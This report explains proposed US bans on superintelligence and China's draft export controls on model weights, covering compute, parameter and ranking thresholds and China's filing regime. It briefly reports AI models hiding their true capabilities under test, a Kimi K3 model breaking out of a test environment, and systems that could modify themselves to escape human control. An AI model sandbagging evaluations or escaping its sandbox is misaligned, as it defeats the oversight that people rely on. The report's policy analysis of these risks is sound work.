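# Government bans on strong AI in the United States and China, and whether they can be enforced

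## What a ban on strong AI would prohibit

A ban on strong AI is a law that forbids people to build, keep, pass on or run the most capable artificial intelligence systems. In this report, strong AI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, although philosophers have long used the phrase for a machine that has a mind. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date.

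By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had banned the development of strong AI. China had drafted export controls that cover some models, and in Washington Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill would also pause work on advanced systems until a new federal department has its staff and rules in place (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Whether a government could enforce the ban or the pause depends a good deal on exactly what it forbids, which depends in turn on what an AI model physically is.

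### How developers make and run a model

A large language model, the type of system behind most current debate, is a very long series of multiplications and additions. It takes in text as numbers and calculates a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one). The result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. These start out random, so the output is gibberish until training adjusts them. The developer's software runs a passage of text through the model, compares the predicted next token with the real one, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. Developers then train the model further by rewarding useful answers and correct solutions.

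Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at the common size of two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Running it, called *inference*, doesn't change the weights. The machine computes one token, adds it to the text, and computes the next. Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it did.

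The developer of a *closed* model keeps the file, and users send their requests to servers that the developer or a partner controls. The developer can then log requests, refuse some of them, and cut off a customer. The developer of an *open-weight* model lets anyone download the file. The downloader can then run it in private, copy it, or train it a little further on new examples, including ones that undo the original developer's safety training. The developer cannot recall the copies. The training data and the code may well stay private even when the weights are open.

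### Four acts a law can forbid

Training is the activity a government is most likely to detect. A frontier training run uses many expensive chips in one or a few large buildings, and few organisations can afford it. But a ban on training alone would not cover models that already exist or that come from abroad.

A ban on possession reaches both. It also means that enforcers must track files rather than buildings, and the owner of a stolen model may not notice the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Some American proposals already go partway towards such a ban. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary published before the bill, describes a ban on developing and deploying superintelligence, but it also describes a new agency that would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. That makes sense only if nobody may keep one. The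 US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a separate Senate bill numbered S. 2938, sets up a testing programme and bans no kind of model. Yet its definition of "developer" includes anyone who "owns" an advanced system for use in commerce, so an owner who had never trained anything would have a developer's duties.

Release and export both pass a model from one party to another. For an open-weight model they are much the same, because a file on a public website is available in every country with an internet connection. For a closed model they differ. A company can sell answers to foreign customers for years while the weights stay on its own servers, so a law on exports has to settle whether remote access counts. S. 2938 settles the parallel question for deployment by covering any provision of access outside the developer's custody, and it expressly names open-source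 release. Unlike the other bans, a ban on release is one the state can enforce only in advance, because a single successful breach is permanent.

Finally, a law can forbid particular uses of a model without restricting the model itself. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar's bill includes a prohibition on using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. The state can make the developer of a closed model do much of the policing, because the developer sees users' requests. But if the model is open-weight, there may be no intermediary, and the state would have to find out what people run on their own machines.

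These bans cannot substitute for one another. If a country forbids only the release of superintelligence, a company there may still have it in a data center, while a ban on training alone may still let the country import it.

### Where a law can draw the line

Nobody proposes to ban all software, so a law needs some way to tell the forbidden systems from the rest. The most common device is a threshold of *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is to say one sum or product of two numbers in the format that chips use for fractions. The usual estimate is

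C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Carrying the error backwards takes about four, since the software must compute both how the error passes from layer to layer and how each weight should change. The estimate leaves out some smaller costs, and it fits the later stages of training less well, because there the model generates many trial answers of its own.

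Training a model with 70 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Stan reports that the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would start at 10²⁵ operations, so it would cover this model only if the developer used about 24 trillion tokens or more. S. 2938 defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the same model could be trained on nearly 240 trillion tokens before the law applied.

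Compute is a practical measure for a legislator because the developer knows the figure before the run begins, and an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and the hours they ran, without reading any code. But the law is meant to control what a system can do, and compute measures only the effort put into training it. As methods improve, developers get the same capability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold lets through systems that it would once have caught. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one (*distillation*), which passes on some of the ability with a fraction of the compute. Or the user can let a finished model work longer on each question, which improves the answers without adding to training compute. Hawley and Blumenthal, the sponsors of S. 2938, evidently saw the difficulty. Their bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new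 definition, though it would take effect only after Congress passes a joint resolution to approve it.

A *parameter count* is simpler still, since anyone with the model file can determine it. But size is a poor guide to ability. A small model with more and better training can outperform a large one, and a law that counts parameters gives developers a reason to build such models. Many recent models also send each token through only part of the network, so the law must specify whether it counts all parameters or only those used for each token. If the model in the example instead had 700 billion parameters and used 70 billion for each token, its training compute would be unchanged but its file would be ten times as large.

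A ban could instead set the line by *tested capability*, which is closer to what worries people. The Sanders-Casar bill also does this, prohibiting systems with what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. But nobody can test a system that does not yet exist, so a developer may learn that a model was illegal only after training it. Tests also show only the minimum a model can do, since a model that fails a task today may succeed next month with better instructions or tools. A model may also perform worse under test than it can. S. 2938 provides for this case by including an AI system's hiding of its true capabilities in the definition of "scheming behavior".

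A law could also use a *public ranking* and cover, for example, the top ten models on a leaderboard. It would then keep up with progress without being amended. But it would always cover ten models, however dangerous or harmless they are, and would stop covering a model once ten others outrank it. Models that a developer keeps to itself may not be ranked, and these could matter most. The private body that runs the leaderboard would also be setting the scope of a criminal statute.

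*Intended use* is the traditional test for goods with both civil and military applications. It suits a specialised product, such as a guidance system, better than it suits a general model. The same model file can help a student with chemistry or help a poisoner, and a buyer can easily lie about the intended use.

These tests have different weaknesses, so drafters have some reason to combine them. Sanders and Casar base their pause on compute, which an official can check in advance, and their permanent ban on capability, which is what they fear. The permanent ban therefore depends heavily on the wording of its definition.

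### The meanings of superintelligence in legal texts

In the summary, Sanders and Casar define artificial superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or which someone could easily modify to that level. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill they introduced on 23 September 2026 seems to be narrower. In the definition that Common Dreams quotes from that day, the system "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", and there is no clause about easy modification. An Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), also has "exceeds". With that wording, the permanent ban would no longer cover strong AI that only matches human performance, unless the system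 could also destroy or disempower humanity.

The definition in S. 2938 also requires that an AI "match or exceed" humans across most domains or tasks, but it adds two other requirements. The AI must be able to operate autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, and it must have the potential to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The definition sets out what the Department of Energy would look out for and report on, but it doesn't trigger any prohibition.

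President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, which quotes the order, "Super Intelligence" now means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That law, the US Code's *§ 9401. Definitions*, covers a very wide class of machine-based systems, those that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

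Some imaginary systems illustrate the differences. None of them could overthrow a government or disempower humanity, so only the comparison with human performance matters.

| System | Summary by Sanders and Casar | Bill as Stan describes it | S. 2938 | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals people in most cognitive tasks; only answers questions | Superintelligence | Not superintelligence | Not superintelligence, unless easily modified | "Super Intelligence" |
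| Exceeds people in most cognitive tasks; only answers questions | Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Not superintelligence, unless easily modified | "Super Intelligence" |
| Equals people in most cognitive tasks; works alone for long periods and could rewrite itself to escape control | Superintelligence | Not superintelligence | Superintelligence | "Super Intelligence" |
| Filters spam | Not superintelligence | Not superintelligence | Not superintelligence | "Super Intelligence" |

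The phrase about easy modification matters more than it appears to, because a programmer can often turn a model that answers questions into one that acts by connecting it to other software and feeding its output back to it in a loop. If that counts as easy modification, much of the difference between S. 2938 and the Sanders-Casar summary disappears. The problem is greater for models with open weights, because strangers may modify them using methods the developer had not heard of at release.

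All the capability tests also leave open which humans a system should be compared with. A system might beat the average adult at most tasks and still lose to a specialist in each of them. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* describes the scientists' notion as superiority in every conceivable task and judges current models nowhere near it. A ban based on that notion would not yet cover any system. But if "match or exceed" were read as a comparison with the ordinary adult, a court might have to consider whether the ban covers systems already on sale.

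The White House's usage has no direct legal effect on the bills. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order changes no statute and imposes no duties on private parties. The order did require a proposal for a new statutory definition by late November 2026, but it didn't say whether the public would see it. In the meantime, the same words refer both to what Sanders and Casar would ban and to what the president promises to encourage, so a reader of any official American document from this period has to check which is meant.

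### Legal power, will and detection

People who call a ban on strong AI "impossible" may be referring to any of three different obstacles, and evidence about one is often not evidence about the others.

A state may lack the *legal power* to forbid the act. Its constitution and statutes determine whether the government can forbid it at all, and which branch would have to do so. The renaming order is a small example. A president can tell agencies what to call AI, but, as Arnold & Porter point out, only Congress can change the definition in the statute.

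A legislature may have the power to ban strong AI but lack the will. The Los Angeles Times gives the Sanders-Casar bill little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026. A frightening accident or an election could change the politics within a month, but model weights would still be as easy to copy as before.

A government may also lack the means to *detect and stop violations*. The four acts differ most in this respect. A government might find nearly every frontier training run within its borders and still miss nearly every private copy of an open-weight model, so whether it could enforce a ban depends on the act, the system and the place.

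The obstacles affect one another. Roll Call reported that Casar told reporters some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. People who hold this view may accept a ban in principle but fear that a rival would continue in secret. Better ways to detect work abroad could win their support for a ban at home.

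## China's draft export controls on model weights

China's government has drafted a rule on export, one of the four acts that a ban could cover. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed requiring companies to get a licence before sending the weights of the largest or best Chinese models abroad, and banning the export of a few kinds of AI system altogether. The draft would not ban development. A Chinese company could train a model far above every limit in the draft, keep the model, and sell its answers at home, and the rule would not apply.

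Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not seem to have issued a final version by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a law firm's article dated 3 December, still describes it as a consultation draft. This is weak evidence, because the article also treats the comment period as current and may have been written some weeks earlier. However, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register before exporting since the day of the announcement.

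### The Technology Catalogue before the draft

The draft would amend the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, or Technology Catalogue, which dates from 2001. The government revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025. In MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就调整《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》应询答记者问* (2025), its answers to reporters about the 2025 revision, the ministry says that nobody may export a prohibited technology and that exporting a restricted one requires a licence. Other technologies can be exported freely, but the exporter must register the contract. The restricted list is much longer than the prohibited list, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University.

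Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the licensing procedure, which is set out in other regulations. Before any serious negotiation with a foreign buyer, the exporter applies to the local commerce bureau, which has 30 working days to decide together with the local science authority. If they approve, the exporter may negotiate and sign a contract, then apply for the licence, which takes up to another 15 working days. The contract has no effect until the licence is issued. The official stages alone can therefore take about nine weeks, and a rival may overtake a leading model in less time than that.

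The August 2020 revision put recommendation algorithms, which use data about users to choose what to show them, on the restricted list. The first Trump administration was then pressing ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business, and the revision meant that ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to hand over its algorithm. Algorithms, like model weights, can be sent abroad without going through customs. To the extent that the control worked, it was because the exporter was a large company with a great deal to lose in China. The leading AI developers are in much the same position, but an employee with a copy of the weights may have less to lose.

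In recent years officials have used the Catalogue mostly for materials. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes it as a list of the technologies in which China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries, chiefly rare-earth processing and the production of magnets and batteries. Since 1 July 2026, the Catalogue has also applied to technology that a company moves abroad as part of an investment, under new provisions described in the law firm Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*. A developer that transfers a controlled model to a new foreign subsidiary would therefore probably face the same rules as one that sells the model.

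### The meetings of July 2026

The first public sign that models might join the list came in July 2026, when Reuters reported that MOFCOM had met leading AI companies to discuss limits on foreign access to their models. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, discusses the report in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. The companies reportedly included Alibaba and ByteDance, whose best models were closed, and Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 was by some measures the best open-weight model in the world. Two of Reuters' three sources familiar with the talks said that the talks covered limits on both closed and more open models, that the scope was unsettled, and that the limits might apply only to future models.

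Webster thought the report suggestive but not conclusive. "Limits" could mean that developers would train some abilities out of a model before releasing it, or that they would hold back their most advanced versions. He also pointed out that the Chinese government already had the power to restrict open releases. It had not used that power, which suggested to him that officials did not yet consider the security risk serious enough.

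The October draft partly matches the July report. It covers the weights of leading models and exempts any already public, so it mainly affects future releases. But the ministries propose to license open-source releases automatically, which is much milder than the report had led people to expect.

### The duty in force and the proposals

MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), proposes adding 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of the 23 AI entries, 6 would be prohibited and 17 restricted, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide to the draft by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

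None of these 23 entries yet has the force of a prohibition or a licence requirement. What binds exporters now is registration. Until the amended Catalogue takes effect, anyone who exports a listed technology must first register on the ministry's website, even if the export began before 16 October and is still under way. The duty applies in these cases:

- the exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
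- the exporter licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- the owner or actual controller of technology in China becomes a foreign party;
- MOFCOM gives notice that some other case requires registration.

To register, exporters give the names of both parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration is not a licence and does not mean the technology is already on the controlled list. The announcement sets no test that registrants have to pass. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the Catalogue with such an interim scheme, and thinks its purpose is to collect data for the ministries' final decision. The newsletter also connects the clause about foreign control with Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company. Beijing had undone Manus's sale to Meta by other means.

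It is less clear whether a developer must register before posting weights on a public website. People who download the weights don't negotiate a contract, and the triggers in the announcement seem to be written for exporters who know the recipient. But the registration form has a field for exports without a contract, and ChinaTalk suggests that this may refer to open-source releases and to code that a company shares within its own group. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. On 20 November, the law firm Akin still regarded the range of activities that exporters must register as unsettled (*New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026).

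The proposed prohibitions are narrow. According to Akin's summary, they cover AI that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems by writing malicious code and repeatedly altering it to escape detection. They also cover high-performance agents (models that plan and carry out actions) for use in such systems, models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and certain tools for checking whether media are genuine. The restricted list is more varied and includes the core technology of leading models, tools that find software vulnerabilities, agents above certain levels of performance, designs for AI and memory chips, software for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, voiceprint recognition, and machine translation for China's minority languages.

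MOFCOM published its reasons the same day, in answers that the technology news site ITHome reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The ministry says it wants to prevent the uncontrolled spread and misuse of technology, and to keep AI under human control at all times. That last aim sounds like the concern behind the Sanders-Casar bill, but none of the entries that Akin or Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe would test whether a model could escape human control. The closest are the entries on malicious code and on agents, which mainly concern attacks on state systems or use within them.

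### The tests for a restricted model

A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model if the model met any one of three tests:

- *compute*: training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- *parameters*: the model has at least 2 trillion;
- *ranking*: the model is at a "global leading" level, which the draft explains as a place in the world's top ten.

ChinaTalk's list of core technology includes the finished weights, key checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, the design of the network, and methods that make training or inference more efficient. So a company might need a licence even if it sent a foreign partner only its training code.

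The compute threshold is the same as the one in S. 2938. ChinaTalk notes that it also appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order, a California statute and the American rule on model weights of January 2025, which has since been withdrawn. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached the threshold as of 20 October. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The compute test therefore covers no known Chinese model, and that may not change while Chinese developers are short of chips.

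The parameter test covers several models because many developers with few chips use a *mixture of experts*, a design that sends each token through only part of the network. Adding parameters that most tokens skip usually improves the model but adds very little to its training compute.

One of Alibaba's models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has its dimensions in its name: 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. It passes the parameter test easily. Each training token costs about 6 × 9.5 × 10¹⁰ = 5.7 × 10¹¹ operations, so to reach the compute threshold Alibaba would have had to train it on

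10²⁶ ÷ (5.7 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.75 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or about 175 trillion. With the compute of the largest known Chinese run it could have managed about 35 trillion. If a model of 2 trillion parameters used all of them for every token, by contrast, it would reach the threshold after little more than 8 trillion tokens. For a model of that older design the two tests would come to much the same thing.

ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, lists three other Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai had none, though each had a model near or above 1 trillion and might well exceed 2 trillion with its next. Two later models can be added. Pravda.ru's *MiniMax представила модель M4 с 2,74 трлн параметров*, an article on a Russian news site that is not the most reliable source, reports that the Shanghai company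 MiniMax's new M4 model has 2.74 trillion parameters. unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) describes an open-weight model that China Telecom trained on 8,192 Huawei chips.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Parameter test | Training tokens needed to meet the compute test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Met | about 175 trillion |
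| MiniMax M4 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | Met | about 253 trillion |
| Xing4.1-Preview | 285 billion | 17 billion | Not met | about 980 trillion |

Developers can avoid the parameter test by building models with just under 2 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects that some may do so. A model with 1.9 trillion parameters would cost the same to train as one with 2 trillion and the same number of active parameters, and it would probably perform almost as well.

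The remaining test is based on rankings and could cover models of any size. It refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad. A model can meet the test by placing in the top ten for overall performance, specialised ability, the number of calls users make to it worldwide, safety, training efficiency or "others". The draft does not name a ranking body. ChinaTalk points out that existing rankings often disagree, and that a high place on a single narrow measure might be enough.

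The measure of worldwide use could cover modest models, because people often choose a model for its price. UDN's *Counterpoint Research：AI 主權競爭轉型 模型與平台控制成焦點* reports a forecast by the consultancy Counterpoint Research that at the end of 2027 Chinese models will still account for over two-thirds of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. If officials accepted OpenRouter's figures, the ten most used models would almost certainly include several Chinese ones, and some of those might be small and cheap.

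According to Akin, the ranking test uses a model's rank at the time of export. If a model is below the other two thresholds, an exporter can therefore wait for it to drop out of the top ten and then send it abroad without a licence. The model might drop out while the commerce bureau still has the exporter's application. A company could also sell an unranked model privately to a foreign buyer without triggering the ranking test.

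### Models trained on state data

Two entries in the draft classify models by their training data, regardless of size or quality. The draft would prohibit the export of large models that provide services after training on *core data*, according to the wording quoted in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). It would restrict the export of those trained on *important data*. China's Data Security Law of 2021 defines core data as data that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood and major public interests. Important data is the level below, covering data whose leak, theft or alteration could harm national security or the public interest.

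Chinese law already regulates the transfer of important data abroad. The draft goes further, Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain, because it can apply even when the data stays in China. A company that trains a model on important data there and sends only the weights to a customer may need a licence for the weights.

The restriction does not apply if the public can lawfully obtain the data. It also does not apply if important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data and three other conditions are met: the important data have not substantially improved the model's ability to do research on core technology in the field concerned, the developer has taken the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. The 0.1% limit still allows a lot of data. If officials count in tokens, a training set of 15 trillion tokens could include 15 billion tokens of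 important data, equivalent to 150,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. The restriction therefore depends mostly on the other conditions, which are harder to check. Officials can count the parameters in a model's file, but they cannot tell from the parameters what data the developer used for training. For that they need the developer's records, which the government can demand much more easily from a company in Beijing than from one that has already moved abroad.

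These exceptions apply only to the entry on important data. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters trained without sensitive data would still need a licence under the parameter test.

### Publishing, serving and deploying a model

The draft excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic publication. It also offers an automatic licence for open-sourcing restricted AI technology that is not yet public. Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August, so the rule would not cover them, however highly the model was ranked in October. The rule would cover the model's unpublished training code if the model met one of the tests. A developer that wanted to publish a new model above the thresholds would have to apply for a licence, but MOFCOM promises in its answers to approve such applications more or less on submission.

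The ministry offers the same automatic licence to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad, have their chips made abroad, do joint research with foreign resources or take part in setting international standards. The licence covers only restricted technology, so a developer could not use it to publish a model that fell under one of the prohibitions.

For commercial use, MOFCOM asks whether restricted technology leaves China. When a foreign customer calls a model through an API (which lets one company's software send requests to another's), only the answers leave the country. If the developer installs the model on a machine abroad, the weights leave too, even if the developer continues to operate the model. Similarly, Jincheng Tongda & Neal say that a developer exports a model when it gives a customer the weights to run, even if it keeps all the intellectual property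 rights.

| What the developer does with a restricted model | What leaves China | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Serves foreign users from China through an API, app or website | Answers | Outside the rule |
| Installs a lightweight version on foreign users' own devices | A reduced model | Outside the rule |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | The weights, still in the developer's hands | Licence needed; automatic one available |
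| Gives the weights to a foreign customer | The weights | Licence needed |
| Publishes the weights | The weights, to everybody | Licence needed; automatic one available |

The line is not entirely consistent. A lightweight model on a phone abroad is also a file that has left China, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that the ministry has not defined "lightweight" in any detail, so a company cannot rely on the label alone. API access also lets out some of what the licence is supposed to keep in China, since a foreign customer can use the answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation. The ministry's assurance about APIs also refers only to restricted models. A company whose model was trained on core data could argue that answering a foreigner's question exports no technology, but the ministry has not confirmed this.

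Oddly, a developer would need an ordinary licence to sell its weights to one foreign company but only an automatic licence to publish them for anyone to download. If the commerce bureau refused the sale, the developer could publish the weights and the buyer could download them. Either MOFCOM intends to attach conditions to the automatic licence, or keeping weights from foreign users is not the rule's main purpose. Akin noted in November that MOFCOM had not yet released all the details of these arrangements.

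### How developers have responded

Within a month of the announcement, some of the companies had changed what they released. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, Bloomberg, November 2026) describes new models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI that are worse at attacking computer systems and better at defending them. Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

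The draft explains the changes in cyber ability fairly well. AI that generates malicious code would be on the prohibited list if it met the thresholds, and no automatic licence would be available, so developers that want to keep publishing their models have good reason to keep them off that list. Three weeks is not long to alter a large model, but the companies had more warning than that. MOFCOM said in its answers that the ministries heard the main companies' views before publishing the draft, and Reuters reported that they were in discussions by July.

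Developers also had other reasons to be cautious about releasing their models. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike had found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and that Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute. China's economic planning agency was also speeding up its own safety standards for developers. Z.ai had carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released GLM-5.3 openly in August, two months before the draft appeared. American companies were also restricting their most capable cyber models, though no Chinese rule required it. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, gave a reason unrelated to export law: models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

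The draft is a much weaker explanation for Alibaba's decision not to release its weights. A company that expects an automatic licence has little reason to give up on open release. If anything, it has a reason to hurry, because the rule won't cover technology published before it takes effect, and ChinaTalk expected developers to bring releases forward for that reason. Transpacifica noted at the time of the July report that Alibaba had already kept its best model closed by April, apparently for business reasons. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai went on publishing theirs. Alibaba may have been waiting to see the final rule, but it may also have wanted customers to pay for its best model.

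### Closing the models or acquiring the power to

On one reading, Beijing has begun to close its open models. The draft names weights among the controlled technologies and sets the parameter threshold at a size that several developers' next models are likely to exceed. Officials at the July meetings had reportedly also discussed limits on open models. Ding and Anderson quote Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, who believes that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets that call for tighter export controls. On this reading, the automatic licence is a temporary concession that the ministries will withdraw when they choose.

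The other reading is that the government wants the power to block releases and, for now, a record of them, but does not intend to block many. MOFCOM lists support for open source among its aims and expects most AI technology to remain free to export. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who call the revision timely and routine and say companies can still export restricted technology if they comply with the rules. These quotations are weak evidence, because a state newspaper would be unlikely to quote analysts calling the revision a crackdown. The draft's wording is stronger evidence, because a government that had decided to keep its best weights at home would not normally promise to let developers publish them if they apply.

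The current text favours this milder reading. But even an automatic licence requires a company to tell the state what it is about to release, and to whom, while the state can still prevent the release. The ministries that wrote the list can also revise it, so they could require an ordinary licence for open-source releases without going to the legislature. They could also use licensing to reward friends. MOFCOM already promises easier terms for exports that serve cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would be of little value if everyone got equally easy terms.

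In July Webster named two signs to watch for: closed releases from developers that used to publish their best models, and open models with limits that the government had required. Alibaba's new Qwen is a poor example of the first, because the company had stopped publishing its best models months earlier. The weaker cyber functions in Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro might be an example of the second if officials asked for them, but the developers may have read the draft and made the change on their own. A clearer sign would be the ministry refusing an application to publish a large model, or leaving it unanswered. No such case was publicly known by early December, and none could arise under the licensing rules until the amended Catalogue took effect.

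## China's powers over AI development at home

The draft export controls would not stop a Chinese company from training any model it liked at home, but the Chinese government has other powers over its AI companies. Its internet regulator tests chatbots before the public can use them, and its economic planners have undone the sale of a company that had already moved abroad.

### Filing before launch

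The most developed of these powers comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. Officials interpret this broadly enough to cover nearly every public chatbot or image generator.

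The wording comes from rules of 2022 on recommendation algorithms, under which a company could file up to ten working days after launch. For generative AI the CAC added a much stricter procedure without changing the text. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by a pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor, pieced it together from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. It usually runs as follows:

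1. The company registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. If the product is for the public, the company also submits its own security assessment, the service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It opens test accounts for the provincial office of the CAC, and officials or their contractors try out the model.
4. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
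5. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the company may launch.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reports lawyers' observation that many firms now merely register their assessments. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thinks officials run something closer to a licensing regime, because they withhold acceptance until the model satisfies them. The interviews support Sheehan's view. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always change the model and try again, but that some companies may repeat this process for a long time. The CAC could therefore keep a whole class of models off the public market without a new law, by never accepting their filings.

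So far it has accepted more and more of them.

| Date | Services filed, cumulative | Applications registered, cumulative | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | – | Carnegie Endowment |
| End of 2024 | 302 | – | Carnegie Endowment |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 | Mondaq |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | ABC Color |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Yicai |

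The first two rows come from yearly counts in Scott Singer and Sheehan's paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and the third from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest totals are from Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The second column of figures counts products that only call a model already on file. Local offices register these products separately. According to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026), neither total is a count of models or of companies.

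The number of new services has risen during 2026 from about 30 a month up to April to more than 60 a month since. The CAC may have become more efficient, or it may be reviewing them less closely. In 2024, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up and was thinking of reserving the thorough procedure for risky models.

The tests also have little to do with how capable a model is. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* explains the technical standard that developers follow when they prepare a filing. The standard defines 31 risks and concentrates on "content security", which largely means censorship. Developers run these tests themselves or hire someone to do it, and the authorities then run their own. Officials do not publish what they test for, but the insiders whom Bit Wise interviewed all expected political content to be the top priority. The state therefore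 already checks models at the stage where it could enforce a ban on release, but its reviewers mostly look for things other than capability.

### Research that stays in the laboratory

The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a guide for companies, notes that they exempt research and development not offered to that public, and normally exempt tools for a company's own employees. A developer could train a model far better than any on the market and use it to design the next one without filing anything. The filing system would therefore come too late to prevent any harm that strong AI might do inside the laboratory.

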